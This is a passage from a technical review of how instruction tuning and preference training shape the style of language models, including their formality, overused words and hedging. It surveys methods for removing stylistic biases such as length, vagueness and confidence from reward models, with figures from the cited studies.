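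GPT-4o used nominalizations, such as "destruction" and "consumption", 2.1 times as often as the human authors, and present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", 5.3 times as often. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 showed similar patterns, but the base versions, which were trained only to predict text, stayed close to human rates. Larger models weren't noticeably closer to human style than smaller ones.

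This register only partly matches institutional prose. Official writing often uses the passive voice without naming who acted, but GPT-4o did this about half as often as people did. The words it overused most were "camaraderie" and "tapestry", which sound more like ornate fiction than a government report. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts.

More recent work finds many of the same habits. The models in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) used longer words than people in every kind of writing tested, and almost all of them used more nominalizations. Models also write this way when they revise human drafts. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), three models cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, which made the essays less personal, and by 31% to 56% even when asked for minimal edits. People revising the same kind of draft usually changed the frequency of any part of speech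 by less than 5%.

Neither finding identifies the cause. Reinhart and colleagues attribute the differences to instruction tuning, which for these models includes both training on demonstrations and preference training. They say the cause can't be determined more precisely because developers don't publicly document the process. The task may also favor base models, since they learn to continue a text in its own style.

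*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) comes closer to isolating preference training by comparing released versions of the same model from before and after that stage. It measured whether models write more informally when the user does. Preference training reduced this matching in all ten model lineages tested and reduced matching of British spelling in nine. The prompt format stayed the same, so it can't explain the change.

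This is the clearest evidence that training on preferences makes models less responsive to informality. It doesn't show that a reward model was responsible, because developers can also train a policy directly on preference pairs. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, does this without a separate reward model. And a policy that responds less to informal users may have become more uniform without becoming more formal overall.

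### Overused words and phrases

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested whether people's preferences could explain why a model overuses certain words. They first compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B by having each continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts from 2020. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the instruction-tuned model's. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9.

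They then selected 30 pairs of abstracts with the same content and similar length, where one abstract in each pair had many more of the words that instruction-tuned Llama favors. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where companies often hire raters. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 choices, and 52.4% were for the abstract with more of these words.

By the Bradley–Terry formula, this corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.10. Optimizing at β = 0.1 would turn an even split into about 72 to 28, so a preference too weak to notice in individual choices could become visible in a trained model.

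But the preference itself is uncertain. Juzek and Ward's simple test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them. Their second analysis accounts for this and also gives 52.4%, but with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the true figure could be 50%. The significance test in that analysis compares the estimate with zero instead of 50%, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

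The explanation also fits "nuanced" poorly. To make the word more than 80 times as common at β = 0.1, the reward model would have to give it a bonus of about 0.44. But participants chose the version with more favored words only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced". Juzek and Ward suggest the word may have stood out as typical of AI. Raters might have reacted differently before the word became so common, but the experiment can't show that.

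Researchers have also tested reward models on one phrase. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) studied the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", which is useful for correcting a misconception but pointless if nobody believes X. Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as human writers. The phrase was correct but unnecessary in 52.8% of 307 cases from the models, compared with 33.3% of 33 cases from humans.

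The researchers used five reward models to compare each original answer with a version that said "Y, not X". For the unnecessary uses, three of the models scored the original higher in 68% to 77% of comparisons that weren't ties. A fourth favored it more weakly, and the fifth favored the reordered version. Both versions contain the same information, so the difference in scores comes from the phrasing. Training with these reward models could plausibly make the original phrasing more common. However, Peng and colleagues found that training on demonstrations also tended to make it more common, before any preference training.

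### Demonstrations, rules and system prompts

Developers usually train a model on examples of good answers, called demonstrations, before they use preference data. If the examples are formal, the model will learn to write formally without any reward. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) compared how much each stage narrows a model's writing. It used the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible ways to continue a text at each step. The table shows how much the branching factor fell for two sizes of OLMo 2 in a story-writing task.

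| Model | Drop from demonstrations | Drop from preference training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 14.9% | 25.6% |

Training on demonstrations narrowed the smaller model's range of writing more than preference training did, while the reverse was true for the bigger model. These results show that we can't assume preference training has the larger effect, though a narrower range of writing isn't necessarily more formal.

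The two causes can also affect each other. Developers sometimes have a language model write the demonstrations and a reward model choose the best ones, so a bias in that reward model could reach the policy through the demonstrations. The demonstrations also determine how often the policy writes formally before RLHF begins, which strongly affects how much a given reward bonus can change that frequency.

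Differences between developers also count against a single explanation. In *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words before its later training and none afterwards. It also used less Markdown formatting after that training. An OpenAI model used 14.03 em dashes per 1,000 words, but no base version was available for comparison, and the Llama figures are based on only four em dashes. Still, the Llama result shows that later training doesn't always add the features people associate with AI writing.

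Written rules are another possible cause. For example, a developer that wants its model to sound neutral on political questions can tell raters to prefer neutral answers. The policy would then learn the rule through the reward model, but the neutrality would be intentional. Outsiders can't easily distinguish this from an accidental bias without seeing the raters' instructions.

A developer's standing instructions to a model, called a system prompt, can change the model's style without any training. Added context can have a large effect. For example, a prefix about a supreme court doubled Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of harmless legal texts. A commercial chatbot's style is therefore weak evidence about its reward model unless researchers know its instructions.

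A stronger test would take one model already trained on demonstrations and train copies of it on rewards that differ only in how they treat a given feature. Liu and colleagues came close to this for length. The same design could test formality and vagueness if researchers also checked whether the answers stayed accurate and specific.

### Do trained models become more evasive?

A 2023 comparison by Zhou and colleagues suggests that RLHF made models less likely to hedge. They compared three related GPT-3 models: a base model, one trained on demonstrations and one trained with RLHF. They also compared base versions of Llama 2 with versions trained on both demonstrations and human feedback. In most of their prompts, they asked the models to express how confident they were. The base models and the GPT-3 model trained only on demonstrations used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while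 the RLHF models did the opposite.

For GPT-3, this suggests that the preference reversed during RLHF, although OpenAI may have changed other things between the models. The reversal also fits the reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested, which scored plain statements highest and hedges lowest. Deployed models in the study likewise rarely mentioned their confidence unless asked. But only six of the nine deployed models used significantly more strengtheners than hedges, and Claude 2 used both about equally.

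Models may also lose hedges for reasons other than rewards learned from human preferences. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, removed many expressions such as "perhaps" and "maybe". That study examined the reasoning models write before they answer, so the effect on answers could differ.

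Newer models can be made to sound hesitant, but it's unclear whether the hesitation means much. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) compared 150 human essays with 75 by four recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models used "performed hesitancy", which sounds uncertain without identifying what is in doubt, about twice as often as people. They also used groups of three parallel phrases nearly twice as often as expert writers. In one sentence, a model listed six uses of algorithms and concluded that they raise "profound, multi-dimensional, and deeply interconnected questions about equity". Readers learn little from that sentence except that algorithms can be unfair.

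This is the closest match to polished evasiveness in a trained model, but the prompts probably contributed to it. They told the models to acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty". The human authors didn't receive these instructions. Bakhshi also didn't compare models before and after preference training, so the study can't show whether reward models caused the style.

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether hedges convey how confident a model is. They estimated confidence by asking the same question repeatedly and checking how often the answers contradicted each other. Across 13 models and 11 datasets, the confidence behind a given hedge varied between tasks, and different hedges often went with similar levels of confidence.

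For several models, much of the information came from whether they hedged at all. Qwen3-32B ranked its expressions of confidence consistently across tasks, with a correlation of 0.88, when Liu and Cohan counted unhedged statements as one of the expressions, but the correlation fell to 0.27 when they left those statements out. A reader could learn something from whether the model hedged, but little from whether it chose "probably" or "possibly". Models that hedge this way aren't necessarily evasive, but their wording seems more precise than it is.

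On refusals, Anthropic suspected in 2022 that training on its early harmlessness labels was making a policy more evasive, and it changed the labels. This is evidence about one way of collecting preferences, and it doesn't imply that current reward models have the same effect.

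## Can a reward model be trained to ignore style?

Training can sharply reduce a reward model's preference for a particular stylistic feature, sometimes with no more than a thousand new examples. Making the model indifferent to the feature is harder, because if the response with the feature is always the rejected one, the model can learn to penalize it. Most methods target length or formatting. One experiment included vagueness and jargon among its targets and had its best results on those two.

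### Adding pairs in which the style loses

Counterfactual data augmentation adds training pairs in which a feature appears only in the losing answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with existing preference data and used GPT-4o to label which answers had a feature such as vagueness. They selected pairs in which neither answer had it, and GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to add it. They then trained the reward model further on pairs in which the original chosen answer beats the rewritten one. The glass question could produce this pair:

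| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair | "Glass is a solid at room temperature." | "Glass is a liquid at room temperature." |
| New pair | "Glass is a solid at room temperature." | "Glass shares many characteristics with liquids, and a range of structural and environmental factors influence its behavior." |

Suppose a reward model scores the chosen answer 2.0, the plain wrong one 0.5 and the vague one 2.3. These scores give the chosen answer an 82% chance of winning the original pair but only a 43% chance of winning the new one. The Bradley–Terry loss pushes the two scores in a pair apart with a strength of 1 − P, where P is that chance. The strength is 0.18 for the original pair and 0.57 for the new one, so the new pair has about three times as much influence. The model can reduce its loss either by detecting the error about glass or by scoring vague wording lower.

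Bharadwaj and colleagues used 500 to 1,000 new pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they also added 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data close to natural conversation. The table shows the changes in percentage points, averaged over four reward models.

| Feature | Change in how often the models chose the styled answer | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for the change in disagreement |
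|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

The miscalibration rate, or average disagreement with people, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Vagueness and jargon account for all of this improvement, and the other three changes could be due to chance. Scores on RewardBench barely changed.

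Training against structure moved the reward models away from people's preferences, because people already liked structured answers about as often as the models did. A weakness of the method is that the answer with the targeted feature always loses in the new pairs, so a model can't learn from them that the feature is sometimes useful.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained models not to favor length, jargon and vagueness, all at once, using 500 pairs for each. The models then chose answers with jargon just over 23% of the time, close to the human rate of 20.9%, and their preference for vague answers fell from about 61% to 38.5%. RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9%.

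These results may not carry over to vague writing in general. GPT-4o wrote the vague answers for both training and testing from the same instructions, so the models may have learned to recognize one kind of vagueness, in which an answer mentions many topics without explaining any. Testing the trained models on evasive corporate statements written by people would show whether they had learned something broader.

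### Separating length from content

In the pairs above, the losing answer is both worse and more heavily styled, so either difference could explain its loss. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, varied length and content separately. They took pairs in which the preferred answer, A, was longer than the other, B. A language model rewrote A at B's length without changing its meaning. If a reference reward model had favored the original A over B but favored B over the shortened A, they added a training pair in which B beats the shortened A. They also made versions of A with the same length but worse content, and trained the reward model to prefer the original.

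This took about 400 times as many training pairs as Bharadwaj and colleagues used for length. GPT-4o-mini generated about 945,000 rewritten pairs from 50,000 sampled ones, and 412,286 remained after filtering.

Kim and colleagues tested both reward models on Arena comparisons in which the person had chosen a much shorter answer. The original model agreed with the person 24.9% of the time and the retrained one 49.3%. But the retrained model was right only 50.6% of the time on RewardBench, about chance, so its agreement near 50% could mean that its scores barely distinguished better answers from worse ones. The labels also depend on the reference reward model judging answers well once their lengths are equal.

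The policies trained on these rewards are better evidence that the method worked. The policy trained with the original reward model had a length-controlled win rate of 19.0% against Llama 2 7B Chat. With the retrained model, the rate was 37.2% and the answers were 45% shorter, so verbosity can't explain the improvement.

A version of the training that updated only a small set of added weights left agreement with Arena users at 24.8%. Bharadwaj and colleagues successfully used the same kind of limited update on vagueness and jargon, so it can change at least some stylistic preferences.

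### Training against many biases at once

Zhou, Huang and colleagues trained reward models and LLM judges against all the biases in JudgeBiasBench that apply to them, including preferences for length, appeals to authority and assertive wording. For most biases, GPT-4o wrote additional wrong answers that looked plausible, contained a subtle error and prominently displayed the feature the bias favors. GPT-4o then checked whether the original chosen answer was still better, and the researchers discarded the 11.9% of cases that failed this check.

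For reward models, the loss compares the chosen answer with all the wrong ones at the same time:

loss = −log [exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s⁻/τ) + Σ exp(s̃ᵢ/τ))]

Here s⁺ is the score of the chosen answer, s⁻ that of the original rejected answer and each s̃ᵢ that of an added wrong answer. The setting τ controls how much differences in score matter. With τ = 1 and no added answers, the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

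The LLM judges first learned from 100 examples of GPT-4o's reasoning for each bias. In reinforcement learning, they then earned one point for a correct verdict and lost half a point for the wrong format.

| Model | Biased examples in training | Correct choices reversed | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy after the bias was added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | No | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
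| Qwen2.5-7B judge | Yes | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B reward model | No | 33.3% | 77.0% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B reward model | Yes | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B reward model | No | 31.2% | 79.8% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B reward model | Yes | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% |

The new data mattered more than the new loss. The Qwen reward model reversed 14.4% of its correct choices when trained on the biased examples with a more conventional pairwise loss, and 30.4% when trained with the new loss but without the biased examples.

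All three models trained on biased examples were more accurate on the pairs with added bias than on the original pairs. The test usually moves the feature from the better answer to the worse one, so a model that has learned to penalize the feature will be more accurate on the altered pairs. The benchmark's filtering with Gemini 2.5 Pro may also account for some of the increase. Adding the same features to the better answer would show whether the models ignore the features or penalize them.

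The effects on general accuracy were mixed. The Llama reward model's accuracy fell from 60.6% to 56.6% on JudgeBench, another test of judges, but rose from 67.3% to 70.1% on RM-Bench.

This training could indirectly help hedged answers by making a reward model less likely to favor a wrong answer because it sounds confident. But GPT-4o added only wrong answers and left the chosen ones unchanged, so the new data doesn't directly train a reward model to recognize that a correct answer can be hedged.

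### Borrowing answers from other prompts

The methods so far require a developer to know which features to target. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by reusing answers from other prompts. It distinguishes qualities that depend on the prompt from "artifacts" such as length, formatting and stock phrases, which can influence raters regardless of the question. If 80% of winning answers are longer, a reward model can be right 80% of the time by always choosing the longer answer.

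The training data combined each prompt's own two answers with four answers to two other prompts. An answer to the right prompt always beats an answer to another prompt, even if it lost its original comparison. Two answers to other prompts tie. For the glass question, even "Glass is a liquid" would beat an excellent answer about exercise, while two answers about exercise would tie.

This gives 14 new pairs for every original one, eight with a winner and six ties. Suppose 60% of chosen answers and 40% of rejected ones contain bold text. In the eight new pairs with a winner, half the winners and half the losers are answers that were chosen in their original pairs, so bold text appears in 50% of winners and 50% of losers. Including the original pair changes the figures to 51% and 49%. Bold text is now a very weak predictor of which answer wins, and nobody had to identify it as a problem.

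In one experiment, this raised a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Policies trained with the ordinary reward model had a length-controlled win rate of 33.5% on AlpacaEval, compared with 52.5% for those trained with the new one. These are large gains for data that required no new writing or human labels, but the benchmarks measure overall performance, not how much any particular bias fell.

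The new pairs may also be too easy. A reward model could learn to score off-topic answers lower, yet still score the answer with more bold text higher when both are on topic. It would then match nearly all the new labels but remain biased in ordinary comparisons.

Training with answers borrowed from other prompts might still help with some kinds of vagueness. It rewards answers that address their own prompt, and a sentence like "Many factors can influence the outcome" would fit almost any prompt. It would help less with vague answers that mention the right topic.

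*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes Crome, a method that trains a reward model on two kinds of answer pairs. For the first kind, a language model rewrites an answer to improve or worsen a quality that should affect its score, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. The second kind places two answers under an unrelated prompt and labels them a tie, which discourages the reward model from scoring them differently for their style. A developer therefore has to specify the qualities that make an answer good, but doesn't have to list everything that might bias the score. If specificity is one of those qualities, the method could directly train the reward model to score vague answers lower.

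### Changing the training objective

A developer can also leave the data alone and change what the reward model learns from it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two outputs, a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L. The sum of the two has to predict people's choices. An additional loss encourages them to separate:

|correlation(r_Q, length)| − correlation(r_L, length)

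This is lowest when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. The researchers then discard the length score and train the policy on the quality score. They report that this almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length and produced better policies at a given length than subtracting a penalty for each token.

The method needs no new pairs, but when better answers tend to be longer, it can remove some of the effect of quality, as length-controlled AlpacaEval can. Kim and colleagues tested their own version of ODIN on a small model. It made the policy's answers much shorter, but the length-controlled win rate fell from 17.0% for the starting policy to 12.2%. Their version may have worked less well than the original, which used a different base model.

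Correlation can also miss some relationships. If a reward model favors medium-length answers over both short and long ones, the correlation can be zero even though length strongly affects the score. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, used mutual information instead, which is zero only when two variables are completely independent. Their objective is to maximize

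I(preference; prompt and answers) − λ · I(preference; b)

The first term measures how much the prompt and answers reveal about the preference. The second measures how much the preference reveals about b, a label for the unwanted feature, such as which answer is longer. A larger λ puts more weight on removing the bias.

These quantities are too hard to compute directly, so the researchers approximated the first with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. For the second, they trained a small classifier to guess b from the reward model's internal representation of the two answers, while training the reward model to make b harder to guess. The method needs no new answers, but every training pair needs a label for the feature.

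The correlation between length and reward on RM-Bench fell only modestly, from 0.533 to 0.468, so the share of variation in reward associated with length fell from about 28% to 22%. The chosen answers in the training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones, yet the ordinary reward model gave longer answers higher scores. In another experiment, accuracy on RM-Bench's hard setting rose from 39.9% to 44.3%, which is still below chance.

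The method worked much better on formatting. Li, Cheng and colleagues planted a few pairs favoring bold text and lists in the training data, as Zhang, Xiong and colleagues had done. The ordinary reward model then preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%, compared with 51.2% and 52.0% for the corrected model. A bias planted in a few pairs may be easier to remove than a length bias that runs through a whole dataset, because length is often mixed up with real differences in quality.

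### Rewarding the right level of confidence

A reward model shouldn't ignore expressions of confidence, because readers use them to judge how far to trust an answer. Leng and colleagues used confidence scores from 0 to 10 to train for a ranking close to the one Fein and colleagues proposed, in which hedging raises the rank of wrong answers only. Their two methods are named after proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for training policies on rewards.

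The first, PPO-M, changes the reward model. It makes two copies of each answer, one with a random high confidence score and one with a random low score, and uses the loss

−log sigmoid(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log sigmoid(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

PPO-M teaches the reward model to prefer high confidence in chosen answers and low confidence in rejected ones. It never compares a chosen answer with a rejected one, so the researchers applied it to reward models that had already learned ordinary preferences. It doesn't need an answer key, but if raters chose a wrong answer, it would teach the reward model to favor confidence in that answer.

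The second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the confidence score from each answer, has the reward model score what remains, and calculates

reward = r̂ + 2(r̂ − average)(s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the score without the confidence statement, "average" is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. If the average is 1.0, the rewards are as follows.

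| Score without confidence | Reward with s = 0.9 | Reward with s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.80 | 1.40 |
| 0.2 | −0.44 | 0.68 |

A policy therefore gains by expressing high confidence in answers that score above average and low confidence in the rest. However, the reward is linear in s, so the best strategy is to state either complete confidence or none, even when the policy is 60% sure. A reward of −(s − c)², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, would be highest on average when s equals the probability of being right, but computing it would require knowing which answers are correct.

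The next table shows results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without first writing out its reasoning. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Separation is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one, where 50% is no better than guessing.

| Test | Error, ordinary PPO | Error, PPO-M | Error, PPO-C | Separation, ordinary PPO | Separation, PPO-M | Separation, PPO-C |
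|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 6.8% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 65% | 61% | 59% |
| CommonsenseQA | 17.3% | 12.1% | 4.6% | 58% | 56% | 58% |
| Professional knowledge | 40.8% | 38.5% | 33.2% | 49% | 49% | 53% |
| TruthfulQA | 42.5% | 39.9% | 34.9% | 54% | 58% | 49% |
| Object counting | 50.8% | 47.9% | 44.1% | 50% | 52% | 53% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 83.9% | 80.3% | 50% | 57% | 53% |

Both methods reduced calibration error on every test, and accuracy changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Asking for confidence during training without correcting the reward model raised calibration error on CommonsenseQA from 17.3% to 22.2%.

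However, the policy's confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. On CommonsenseQA, PPO-C cut the calibration error by almost three quarters without improving this separation. The policy probably became less confident overall, which brings its average confidence closer to its accuracy but doesn't help a reader decide which answers to check.

These methods also rely on numbers that the prompt requests rather than phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". The PPO-M loss could be adapted to such phrases by comparing answers with and without a hedge. Replacing the chosen and rejected answers with known correct and wrong ones would bring it closer to the ranking Fein and colleagues proposed.

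### Choosing a method for institutional prose

The methods differ in what a developer has to know beforehand and how much data they need.

| Method | Must the developer name the bias? | New data | Hedging, formality or vagueness as a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual augmentation (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Yes | 500 to 1,000 rewritten pairs per feature | Vagueness and jargon |
| Length and content pairs (Kim and colleagues) | Yes | 412,286 pairs | None |
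| Training against many biases (Zhou, Huang and colleagues) | Yes | Additional wrong answers for each pair | Assertive wording over hedges |
| RRM | No | 14 recombined pairs per original pair | None |
| Crome | No, but it needs a list of good qualities | Rewritten answers and ties | None specifically |
| ODIN | Yes, as a number | None | None |
| Mutual information (Li, Cheng and colleagues) | Yes, as a label | Labels for existing pairs | None |
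| PPO-M | Yes | High- and low-confidence copies of each answer | Numerical confidence |
| PPO-C | Yes | Prompts that ask for confidence | Numerical confidence |

None of these methods targets formality separately, although jargon overlaps with it. A developer could target it with training pairs that each contain one formal and one plain answer, only one of which is correct. The correct answer would always be preferred, and it would be the formal one in half of the pairs. Formality then wouldn't predict which answer is preferred, so the pairs wouldn't train the reward model to score formal writing higher or lower.

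Training a reward model to penalize vagueness would require a third kind of pair, in which a specific correct answer ranks above a vague correct one. Without such pairs, the model would learn to ignore vagueness, even when a vague answer leaves out the detail that the reader asked for.

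## Can a finished reward model be corrected without retraining it?

Several methods can weaken a stylistic bias in a finished reward model, and the simplest takes seconds. They work best on length and hedging biases, and none targets formality or vagueness. A correction can also reverse a bias, and one that looks right on average can fail when the reward model compares answers to the same prompt.

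### Subtracting the trend from the score

The simplest correction leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that a reward is the sum of an answer's true quality, r\*, and a bonus, b, that depends only on a measurable feature c, such as length:

r(x) = r\*(x) + b(c(x))

One method estimates the length bonus by averaging the rewards of all answers of similar length, then subtracts that average from each answer's score. Suppose a 400-word answer scores 3.0 and a 100-word answer to the same prompt scores 2.5. If answers of about 400 words average 2.2 and answers of about 100 words average 1.4, the corrected scores are 0.8 and 1.1, so the shorter answer now ranks higher. A refined version replaces the average with a local regression, which gives more weight to answers closer in length.

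The method needs only a set of scored answers, with no training or human labels. Correcting about 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

The method relies on the strong assumption that answers of different lengths are equally good on average. If longer answers are in fact better, it removes some of the effect of quality, as ODIN can. Huang and colleagues offer a setting that subtracts only part of the trend, but a developer can't determine from the scores which part is bias.

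Across 33 reward models, the regression version raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 percentage points, with changes from −1.0 to +9.2. The average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023. That fall was almost guaranteed, because the researchers estimated the trend from the same answers they tested it on. The gain in accuracy is better evidence, since the method didn't use any information about which answers were preferred. Applying the method to headings, lists and bold text instead of length raised accuracy by 1.86 points.

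A weakness is that the trend combines answers to many prompts, while best-of-n sampling compares answers to a single prompt. If the trend comes only from differences between prompts, subtracting it will penalize longer answers to every prompt.

Fein and colleagues found this problem when they applied the method to AlpacaEval prompts with 64 answers each. The average size of the correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts but rose slightly within prompts, from 0.10 to 0.12. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the within-prompt correlation went from +0.09 to −0.23, so a slight preference for longer answers became a stronger preference for shorter ones.

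### Removing a direction from the model's internals

A reward model converts a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, h. Its final layer multiplies these by a list of weights, w, and adds the results to get the score. A bias can therefore enter the score through a particular direction in the space of h. Fein and colleagues look for that direction and remove it.

To find the direction for hedging, they gave the reward model pairs of answers that differed only in whether they opened with a hedge. They then calculated

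p = (average h of hedged answers − average h of direct answers), scaled to length 1

This is called a difference-of-means probe. The next step, null-space projection, removes the part of h that lies along p:

h_null = h − α(p · h)p

With α = 1, it removes all of that part.

In two dimensions, suppose an answer has h = (3, 4), the bias direction is p = (1, 0) and the weights are w = (0.5, 1). The original score is 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 5.5. Removing the component along p leaves (0, 4), so the score falls to 4. A second answer with h = (1, 4.5) falls only from 5 to 4.5, because less of its score came from the bias direction. The correction therefore moves the second answer ahead of the first.

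The correction worked well for hedging. Before it, the five reward models' accuracy in scoring a correct answer above a direct wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 points when the correct answer was hedged. Afterwards, the average drop was about zero. The models also scored a hedged wrong answer above a direct one much more often. The rate rose from between 5% and 34%, depending on the model, to between 46% and 70%.

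The drawback was a weaker preference for directness when the answer was right. Before the correction, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct correct answer above the hedged one on 99.7% of the MMLU questions it could answer. Afterward, it did so on only 65.4%, when the ideal ranking would have kept the figure near 100%. On questions it couldn't answer, the figure fell further, from 98.6% to 33.7%, so the model's reaction to a hedge now depended partly on whether it could answer the question.

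Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before the corrections and between 69.3% and 70.1% after them. The statistical test was lenient, since it only ruled out an average loss of more than 5 points, but the largest measured loss was 0.8 points.

The hedging probe also seems to work on more than the one phrase used to build it. In 257 comparisons from RewardBench 2, it changed which answer a reward model preferred. GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each answer expressed on a scale from 1 to 10, and the newly preferred answers averaged 3.29, against 2.40 for the others. The ratings don't measure whether the newly preferred answers were better.

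The length probe transferred less well to other kinds of prompts. Fein and colleagues built it from padded mathematics solutions, which most of the models scored too low. Correcting AllenAI-Llama-8B with this probe raised its accuracy on padded correct solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%. But on the more varied prompts of RewardBench 2, the model already gave longer answers higher scores, and the probe increased the correlation between length and score from 0.37 to 0.44. For AlpacaEval, the researchers therefore built new probes from the benchmark's own answers, which reduced the average within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04. A developer would probably need to build a probe from prompts like those the reward model will score.

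Reducing length bias clearly helped only one of the five reward models pick the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems. DeBERTa, the most biased of the five, improved from 32.8% to 36.4% accuracy. The others changed by 0.2 points or less, so average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

### Why some biases resist a linear fix

Removing a direction also removes anything useful that the model represents along it. At full strength, the confidence probes raised the correlation between Skywork-Qwen-8B's preferred confidence level and its accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, whose preferences were already more informative. At half strength, they left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation unchanged.

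Sycophancy was even harder to correct. Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to each question and built a probe from answers that agreed or disagreed with the suggestion. An ideal correction would stop a reward model from following wrong suggestions but let it accept right ones. On a set of varied reasoning tasks, AllenAI-Llama-8B followed wrong suggestions 55.4% of the time before the correction and 52.4% after it. On questions it had got wrong, it accepted right suggestions 78.0% of the time before the correction and only 19.6% after it. On mathematics, it followed wrong suggestions more often after the correction.

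The probe captured agreement in general, but agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong. A single direction for agreement cannot represent both whether the response agrees and whether the user is wrong.

The researchers checked this explanation by training a simple classifier to separate two groups of answers using h, removing the direction it used, and training another. Each classifier's score is how often it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 50% is chance. For padded and concise solutions in AllenAI-Llama-8B, the score fell from 99.6% to 50.9% after one removal, so a single direction held nearly all the information. For hedged and direct answers in Skywork-Qwen-8B, it fell from 93.1% to 56.1%. But for harmful and helpful agreement, even the first classifier scored only 49% to 77%, depending on the reward model, so there was no clear direction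 to remove.

Vagueness might be hard to correct for a similar reason. Vague and specific answers differ partly in the details that make an answer useful, so projecting out that difference could leave a reward model unable to reward those details. Projection suits features that should not affect the score, such as bold text that adds no information. Formal word choice may be closer to this kind of feature, provided the probe comes from pairs of answers with the same content.

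### Resetting individual neurons

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, work on individual neurons throughout the reward model, with a method called CIRM. It covers five features that a program can count:

- length in characters
- paragraph breaks
- the share of the answer's words that also appear in the prompt
- exclamation marks
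- bold text

CIRM uses 500 examples from RewardBench to find the neurons whose activity rises or falls most consistently with each of five features. When the reward model scores a new answer, CIRM sets these neurons to their median values from the 500 examples. This is meant to estimate what each answer would score if all answers were alike in those five features. The method changed 1.7% of the neurons in the reward model GRM and less than 0.1% in FsfairX.

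In one example of CIRM's effect, the question is why leaves change color in autumn. The wrong answer is long, uses bold text and includes a made-up "autumn hormone", while the correct one is short and plain. FsfairX originally scored the wrong answer slightly higher, at −3.03 against −3.05. With CIRM, the wrong answer scored −3.13 and the correct one −3.06.

The overall results are much weaker. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is plainer than the correct one in the easy setting and more elaborate in the hard setting. The length penalty subtracts 0.001 from the reward for each character.

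| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM | Length penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM | Post-hoc calibration | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| GRM | CIRM | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
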